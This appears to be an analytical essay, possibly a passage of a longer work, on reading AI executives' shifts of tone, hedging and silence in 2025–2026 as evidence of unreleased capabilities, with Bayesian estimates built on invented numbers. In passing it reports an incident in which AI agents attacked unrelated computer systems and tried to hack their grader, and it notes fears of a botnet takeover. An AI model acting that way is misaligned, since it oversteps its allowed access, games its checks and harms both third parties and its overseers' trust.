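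Employees of AI companies often hold shares, which gives them a financial reason to describe the models as powerful. Unless they also hope to bring about a slowdown, it is against their interest to claim that the company could never sell its best products, because the shares would lose value if that were true. Anonymity lets them exaggerate without harm to their reputations, but they could lose their jobs if their employers identified them. SB 53 protects certain safety staff who report serious dangers to the attorney general, federal authorities or senior colleagues, but it does not protect them for talking to Axios.

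The first claim has the best outside support. OpenAI's chart had just shown an internal model ahead of GPT-6.2 at predicting text. Four days before the article appeared, Anthropic had announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis made with an unreleased version of Claude. A reader who knew of both would already have thought it very likely that the companies had unreleased models much stronger than their public ones. For that reader, the article was more informative about the companies' reluctance to release them, which can't be inferred from a proof or a loss curve.

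In the replies Mills quotes, neither company disputed the claim about capability. An OpenAI spokesperson said that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said it might hold back even if doing so hurt the company, and that it had already delayed pretraining of a recent model to improve security. Both replies make it more believable that safety concerns were affecting the companies' schedules, though a company would also rather attribute a late model to safety than to a shortage of chips or a failed training run.

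## Changes of tone, hedging and silence in 2025 and 2026

Outsiders who cannot question a company's staff often look for clues in how its executives talk. A confident executive who turns cautious may have seen something alarming in the lab, or may only be dealing with a bad product launch. To tell which, a listener has to know what the executive said before and what else was happening at the time.

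### Altman's three messages in 2025

Within eight months, Altman gave three different impressions of OpenAI's progress. In early January 2025, he was confident that the company knew how to build AGI. On 20 January, he asked people online to "cut your expectations 100x" and wrote that OpenAI had not built AGI and would not deploy it the next month. In August, he told CNBC that AGI was "not a super useful term".

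The two January statements do not conflict, since Altman could believe he knew how to build AGI without having built it. Between the two statements, the audience's expectations had changed. OpenAI employees had been posting their teasers, and the day before Altman's request Axios had reported that a leading company, possibly OpenAI, would soon announce agents with PhD-level skills. Within two weeks OpenAI released one agent that operated a web browser and another that wrote research reports. A company about to launch such products would want to quash a rumour of AGI, however good the products were.

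His denial was still the most informative of the three statements. "Nor have we built it" is a claim about the present, and OpenAI's staff would have known if it was false. He also made it the day before he appeared at the White House to announce Stargate, a plan to invest up to $500 billion in data centres, when a rumour of AGI might have helped him. But the denial ruled out only AGI, so OpenAI could still have had a large capability surge that fell short of it.

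The August remark came the day after OpenAI launched GPT-5, when CNBC asked whether the model brought the world closer to AGI. Many users were disappointed with GPT-5, so a listener might have concluded that progress had stalled and that Altman was quietly dropping the goal. Three facts count against this reading:

- He had played down the term before. In December 2024 he guessed that AGI would matter less than people think, and in February 2025 he called it "a weakly defined term".
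- OpenAI was renegotiating its contract with Microsoft, whose rights to OpenAI's technology would shrink once OpenAI reached AGI. Altman had a commercial reason to be careful with the word.
- OpenAI did have something better. Its experimental model had reached gold-medal level at the Mathematical Olympiad three weeks earlier, and about a week after the interview Altman told reporters that the company had models better than GPT-5 but lacked the capacity to offer them.

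By October he was setting dates for an automated research intern and an automated researcher, so his cooler tone had not been a sign that OpenAI had nothing in reserve.

### Amodei's position before September 2026

Amodei's baseline is easier to establish because he sets out his views in long essays. In January 2026 he warned of serious risks but also of "doomerism", and criticised people who had called for extreme actions in 2023 and 2024 without the evidence to justify them. He argued that trying to slow the technology substantially would not work, because other companies and authoritarian countries would carry on.

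Amodei later sounded firmer about dates. In January he had spoken of "a decent chance" of powerful AI within one to two years. In June, in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (Amodei, 2026), he wrote that it was likely if scaling laws, the regular gains in ability that come with more computing power, continued "for only a year or two longer". The June wording is stronger, but that forecast depended on a condition, and its one to two years started five months later. Anthropic had also announced Mythos in between, so outsiders already knew of a reason for him to become more confident.

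Amodei also sounded somewhat impatient in the June essay. He listed the policies safety advocates had pursued until then, such as transparency laws and chip export controls, and wrote that these were "not enough". He was already moving towards stronger measures, though he had not yet asked anyone to slow down.

### The essay of 12 September

Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI companies "must slow the pace" at which they make their models more capable. Introducing a translation in *Dario Amodei pide que se frene el desarrollo de la IA*, Puel (2026) asked whether Amodei was changing his doctrine.

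He favored slowing down, though he did not ask companies to stop. He explained that "pacing" meant taking enough time to make models safe and letting outside evaluators confirm it. He also didn't say that he had been wrong before. He argued that slowing down had made little sense in 2023 because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones, and compared it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Models had since become worth studying, he said, so an extra year or two would be useful.

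That argument would hold even if AI had improved at a steady rate and had just reached the point where the models were worth studying. But Amodei gave two further reasons for changing his mind, and one of them was about speed.

He wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since "roughly this summer", mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. The claim gives a starting date and a cause but no number. METR's November assessment supported it, at least for Anthropic, if "drastically faster" meant about twice as fast. On 12 September, an outsider could not have known whether it meant 1.5 times as fast or five times as fast.

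His other reason was an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A swarm of AI agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and had tried to hack the program that graded them. Amodei feared that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He said only that this "could" happen, so he would not be proved wrong if no such attack occurred in 2027.

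Ten weeks after the essay, an Anthropic mathematician announced that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude. The work that led to the proof started in October, so the essay cannot have been a hint about it.

### How far a call to slow down should move a listener

Suppose a listener hears that the head of an AI company has called for a slowdown, but hasn't read his reasons. Before hearing this, the listener put the chance of a surge at 10% (all numbers here are invented). An executive who has seen a surge has a 30% chance of making such a call, compared with 5% for one who hasn't. The likelihood ratio is 0.30 ÷ 0.05, or 6, so the odds of a surge rise from 1:9 to 6:9, which is a 40% chance.

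A boast in the earlier example raised the same 10% to only 12.5%. A call to slow down has more effect because executives seldom make one, so the 5% in the calculation is low. But it describes an ordinary month, and September 2026 was not ordinary. Amodei had at least four other reasons to make the call:

- **Security incidents.** METR had published its investigation of the Hugging Face incident on 26 August, and Amodei acknowledged similar but milder incidents at Anthropic. He might have asked for a slowdown after these even if progress had been steady.
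- **Staff pressure.** Employees of the leading companies have published an open letter on pacing, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Caution also helps with hiring. Amodei says that many recruits joined Anthropic because of its responsible practices, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down.
- **Regulation.** If new rules are coming anyway, a company that proposes them first can influence what they require.
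- **Advantage over rivals.** A speed limit for everyone protects whoever is in front. Amodei wrote that a coordinated slowdown would give companies time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

Each of these makes the call more likely with or without a surge, but raises the lower rate by a larger proportion. The table adds them one at a time, again with invented rates.

| What the listener allows for | Chance of the call if there is a surge | Chance if there is none | Likelihood ratio | Chance of a surge after the call |
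|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 30% | 5% | 6.0 | 40% |
| Security incidents | 35% | 12% | 2.9 | 24% |
| Staff pressure as well | 38% | 16% | 2.4 | 21% |
| Coming regulation as well | 40% | 20% | 2.0 | 18% |
| Advantage over rivals as well | 42% | 25% | 1.7 | 16% |

The security incidents do the most to weaken the call as evidence about unreleased models. Once a listener knows of one public event that could have prompted the call, further explanations matter less.

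Some of these explanations may themselves result from a surge. Agents are more likely to break into other companies' systems after a jump in their abilities, and employees may be pressing for caution because of what they have seen an internal model do. A listener who heard about the Hugging Face incident in August should therefore have raised the 10% then, but should not have raised it again in September just because Amodei mentioned the same incident.

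Amodei also said in the essay that progress had sped up. Suppose that 70% of executives calling for a slowdown would say this if they had seen a surge, but only 30% would if they had not, because their staff would know it was untrue. This second likelihood ratio, 2.3, would raise the chance of a surge from 16% to 30%. On these assumptions, his statement about speed is stronger evidence than the change of tone that drew the headlines.

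### What the call cost Amodei

His proposal had three steps. First, Anthropic would give outside evaluators lasting, employee-like access. Second, AI companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Third, the United States and other democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed only to the first step, and the other two would require nothing of it until others agreed.

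The commitment on evaluators had some value because evaluators with inside access can contradict a company's public statements, as METR did over Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic acted on the commitment and had begun working with embedded evaluators by the time Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) in November.

A real slowdown could be very expensive for Amodei personally. According to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026), each of Anthropic's seven founders held shares worth more than $20 billion after the company went public. If investors came to believe Anthropic would delay its best models, and the shares fell by a tenth, each founder would lose over $2 billion. The company's 5,300 employees, whose shares were worth an estimated $232 billion in total, would lose about $23 billion.

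Investors evidently did not expect this. They had two months to read the essay before the offering, and they still bought a record $81.3 billion of shares, plus $26 billion in a private sale. They thought either that the slowdown would not happen or that it would not hurt Anthropic. The call for a slowdown therefore seems to have harmed Amodei much less than an actual slowdown would have.

Amodei repeated the promise on 19 November, the day trading began, before ringing the opening bell. He said Anthropic would pace its systems, "taking as long as is necessary", and would not bend to business or political pressure. He gave no date or measure for judging whether the company had kept its word. Outsiders could learn little about internal models from the speech, because he had been making the same commitment since September.

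### The Riemann announcement

The next day Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced on his personal website that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. The News International's *Anthropic's stock market debut overshadowed by AI's claim to solve maths mystery* (2026) reports that he had worked for six weeks with a version of Claude that the public could not use.

Hardly anyone had expected a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in 2026. Days earlier, the central estimate on the forecasting site Metaculus was about 2035. A month before that, Häggström reports, Terence Tao had suggested 2050. The Metaculus figure probably exaggerates the surprise, because many forecasters there do not keep their numbers up to date, as Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. He thinks a current estimate would still have been much later than 2026.

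Some outsiders were less certain than the forecasts suggest. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, the computer scientist Aaronson (2026) recalls that someone at dinner the night before the announcement asked him whether an AI proof was still several years away, and he told them not to be sure. He based his caution on published mathematics, not on hints from executives. The hypothesis says that certain points, called the nontrivial zeros of the zeta function, all lie on one line, and AI had already proved that none is more than 3/8 away from it.

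Mowshowitz also describes a forecast by Claude, which put the chance of such a proof within a 40-day window at 0.05% and called anything above 0.5% "badly miscalibrated". When Claude later reviewed the error, it identified its biggest fault as not treating the question as evidence that a proof might already exist. People who follow AI companies could make the same mistake, since insiders may ask odd questions or make odd remarks because of something they know. But the correction would often be small. If people were 20 times as likely to ask the question when a proof already existed as when it didn't, the question should have raised Claude's estimate from 0.05% to only about 1%.

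The proof showed that Anthropic had an advanced unreleased capability, but it is less clear how suddenly the company acquired it. On 10 August Anthropic had published an earlier attempt with Claude, which failed to prove the hypothesis but raised the share of zeros known to lie on the line from 41.6% to 67.2%. Claude succeeded about three months later. A better model is one likely reason, but Alpöge also had OpenAI's October results to build on, and he wrote that he had steered Claude to the right setting before it "far outpaced" him near the end. Someone who knew only the two outcomes could easily attribute all of the improvement to the model.

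### Whether Anthropic held the proof back

Anthropic's shares started trading on a Thursday, and the company's most famous result, a proof, came out the next day. Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* (2026) remarks that the proof "could have been pre-IPO". The dates suggest that it did exist before the offering, at least in some form.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
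|---|---|
| 6 October | OpenAI posts its 722 manuscripts, including the result with which Alpöge's own timeline begins |
| 15 November | Alpöge messages Amodei to ask about announcing his findings |
| 16 November | Alpöge's timeline ends with a proof of a more general form of the hypothesis |
| 19 November | Anthropic's shares begin trading |
| 20 November | Alpöge publishes his note and the Lean code |
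| 22 November | Some independent experts say the code has convinced them |
| 25 November | Members of the Lean community have by now verified the proof |

Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Researcher Claims to Solve Riemann Problem With Claude* (2026) reports the message to Amodei but dates it only to "Sunday night". The Sunday before the announcement was 15 November. Alpöge called the timing "horrible" and wrote that he could not live "if I waited even longer", which implies that he had already been waiting.

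Anthropic announced the proof too late to help sell shares in its IPO, since investors had already paid the offer price of $83 by 20 November. The shares fell by about 12% on the day of the announcement, according to *Anthropic mathematician claims to prove Riemann hypothesis* (Lee, 2026). *Anthropic Stock Slumps Below IPO Price* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that they had touched $76 by 24 November. The proof need not have caused the fall, since investors were also worried about data-centre spending and a scandal around the head of Nvidia, but there is no sign in the share price that the announcement worked as advertising.

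A more plausible motive for silence would be fear of regulators. News that a model could prove the Riemann hypothesis might have alarmed officials in the week of the sale. Nothing in the published dates rules this out, but there are several innocent explanations:

- **The work was unfinished.** Alpöge was still extending the proof on 16 November.
- **It needed checking.** The Lean code ran to 17.4 million lines. Even on the day of the announcement, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He and Claude Found a Riemann Proof* (2026) found that nobody had published an independent check. A false claim in the week of a record share sale would have been a disaster.
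- **The law discouraged publicity.** Cautious lawyers would have advised against any dramatic announcement while the company was selling shares, whether it was true or not.
- **One employee chose the date.** Alpöge published the note on his own site and denied that the timing was deliberate.

A few days of quiet would have been likely under any of these explanations. To use invented numbers, suppose an outsider sees a 20% chance that Anthropic held the proof back for the sake of the offering. Suppose also that silence from 15 to 20 November was 95% likely if it did and 80% likely if it did not. After the silence, the outsider should raise that estimate only to about 23%.

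The published dates therefore can't decide the matter. It would help to know when Lean first accepted a complete proof and what Anthropic's lawyers advised. Either way, Alpöge's timeline began on 6 October, so the company cannot have hidden the proof for more than about six weeks, and the dates support a gap of only five days.

Outsiders could not have detected this silence in any case, because nobody expected Anthropic to give regular updates on the Riemann hypothesis. Flerov, by contrast, noticed that papers on fission had stopped appearing because physicists had been publishing them regularly.

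### Two calls for limits at the end of November

OpenAI's tone changed in stages. At a *New York Times* conference in the week of Anthropic's share offering, Altman called the rivalry between AI companies "a race dynamic in the fog of war" and said it was time for "more caution, not less caution". By 23 November, Pachocki had proposed industry-wide limits on AI, with perplexity as a common measure (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). A week later, Altman and Brockman took up the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*.

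OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree on how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities and put safeguards in place before each step up (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). The limits could loosen as safety methods improved. OpenAI argued that even a perfectly aligned AI might be beyond human control if it was far enough beyond human understanding. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, quotes the company's strongest statement, that it "would rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control over its future.

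This was a marked change from Altman's recent tone, since he had said in July that the singularity was already here, but less of a change from his warnings of 2015. The post also says that it is "imperative to continue building smarter AI". OpenAI would give up little unless its competitors agreed too, and a limit that can be loosened later may never restrict the company.

Several public events could explain the new tone without any surge at OpenAI. NPR had reported on 16 November that California was suing the company over the Hugging Face incident. Altman had said in September that OpenAI was delaying its share offering, so he had less need to impress investors that autumn. Anthropic had just proved the Riemann hypothesis, and a company that fears falling behind may want a limit on the pace of AI development as much as one protecting its lead.

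The good evidence of a surge at OpenAI by then came from Pachocki's chart of pretraining loss, published eight days earlier. Anyone who had already taken the chart into account had little reason to change their view further on 30 November. The new information in the post was that OpenAI's chief executive and president supported their chief scientist's proposal, which is more informative about the company's policy than about its models.

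Amodei's second essay was also out by 30 November, so it is unclear whether either company was responding to the other. In it he still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", but he now wanted legislation based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement (AI building its own successors without human help), and pacing.

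He had added detail since September but had hardly changed his position. The most suggestive addition is the speed limit on self-improvement, because people rarely ask for laws against things they consider remote. But Anthropic had already shown that it took the possibility seriously in its filing of 10 November, when it told investors that it expected AI to speed up its research past the threshold in its safety policy.

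Mowshowitz argues that Amodei has to say that careful companies can make the risks of AI very small, because Anthropic could not otherwise justify building it. If so, his reassurance has a likelihood ratio close to 1, since he would offer it whatever the internal models were like. A statement that the risks could not be made small would be far more informative, because Amodei wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely, and a company worth more than a trillion dollars would not stop for publicity.

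OpenAI and Anthropic both called for a slower pace that autumn. Together, the two calls should count as little more than one piece of evidence, because the companies were reacting to the same incident and the same politicians, they hire from the same pool of researchers, and their leaders read each other's essays.

### When a change of tone is informative

These episodes suggest four tests for a change in what an executive says:

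1. **It departs from the speaker's baseline.** Amodei's call for a slowdown meant more in September than in November because he had not made one before.
2. **It costs the speaker something.** Giving evaluators access to internal data has a price even if no other company follows, while a proposal that depends on everyone else agreeing may never have one.
3. **It is specific.** "Faster since roughly this summer" can turn out to be false, but "more caution" cannot.
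4. **No known event explains it.** A lawsuit, a failed launch or a share offering can change an executive's tone while the models stay the same.

The table applies them to the main statements of 2025 and 2026.

| Statement | Departs from baseline | Costs the speaker | Specific | Unexplained by known events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman, January 2025: OpenAI has not built AGI | Partly | A little | Yes | No: rumours had got out of hand |
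| Altman, August 2025: AGI is not a useful term | No | No | No | No: GPT-5's launch and the talks with Microsoft |
| Amodei, September 2026: progress is faster, so slow down | Yes | Partly | Partly | No: the Hugging Face incident |
| Alpöge, 20 November 2026: a proof of the Riemann hypothesis | Yes | Yes, if false | Yes | Yes |
| Altman and Brockman, 30 November 2026: limit superintelligence | Yes | Not until others agree | No | No: a lawsuit, a delayed offering and a rival's success |

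Only the proof passes all four, and it is not really a change of tone. Amodei's September essay comes second. The Hugging Face incident could explain his call for caution, but not his statement that progress had sped up, which METR's assessment later supported.

Executives make so many public statements that some will look like a change of tone by chance. If the heads of the five leading companies each made eight notable remarks a month, and 5% of those remarks looked like a change of tone for no particular reason, there would be two false alarms every month. Anyone who went back through the remarks after a breakthrough would nearly always find one that looked like a prediction of it.

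The same tests give different results for different speakers. Musk has promised AI smarter than any human "next year" so often that outsiders would learn nothing from another such promise, but a later date from him would be worth noticing. If Hassabis shortened his estimate for AGI from 5–10 years to one or two, in a month without a launch or an incident, it would be a stronger sign of a surge at Google DeepMind than anything Altman could say about AGI. Zuckerberg has already moved from dismissing fears of AI to pursuing superintelligence, and Meta has spent so heavily on the attempt that outsiders would learn little from more enthusiasm on his part and more from an unexplained cut in that spending.

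A company's silence is easier to interpret once it regularly discloses information. OpenAI and Anthropic have each published a record of how well their models predict text, and Anthropic has let outside evaluators into the company. If either company stopped updating its record while still publishing other results, or if Anthropic ended the evaluators' access without explanation, outsiders could for the first time notice the silence and tell when it began.
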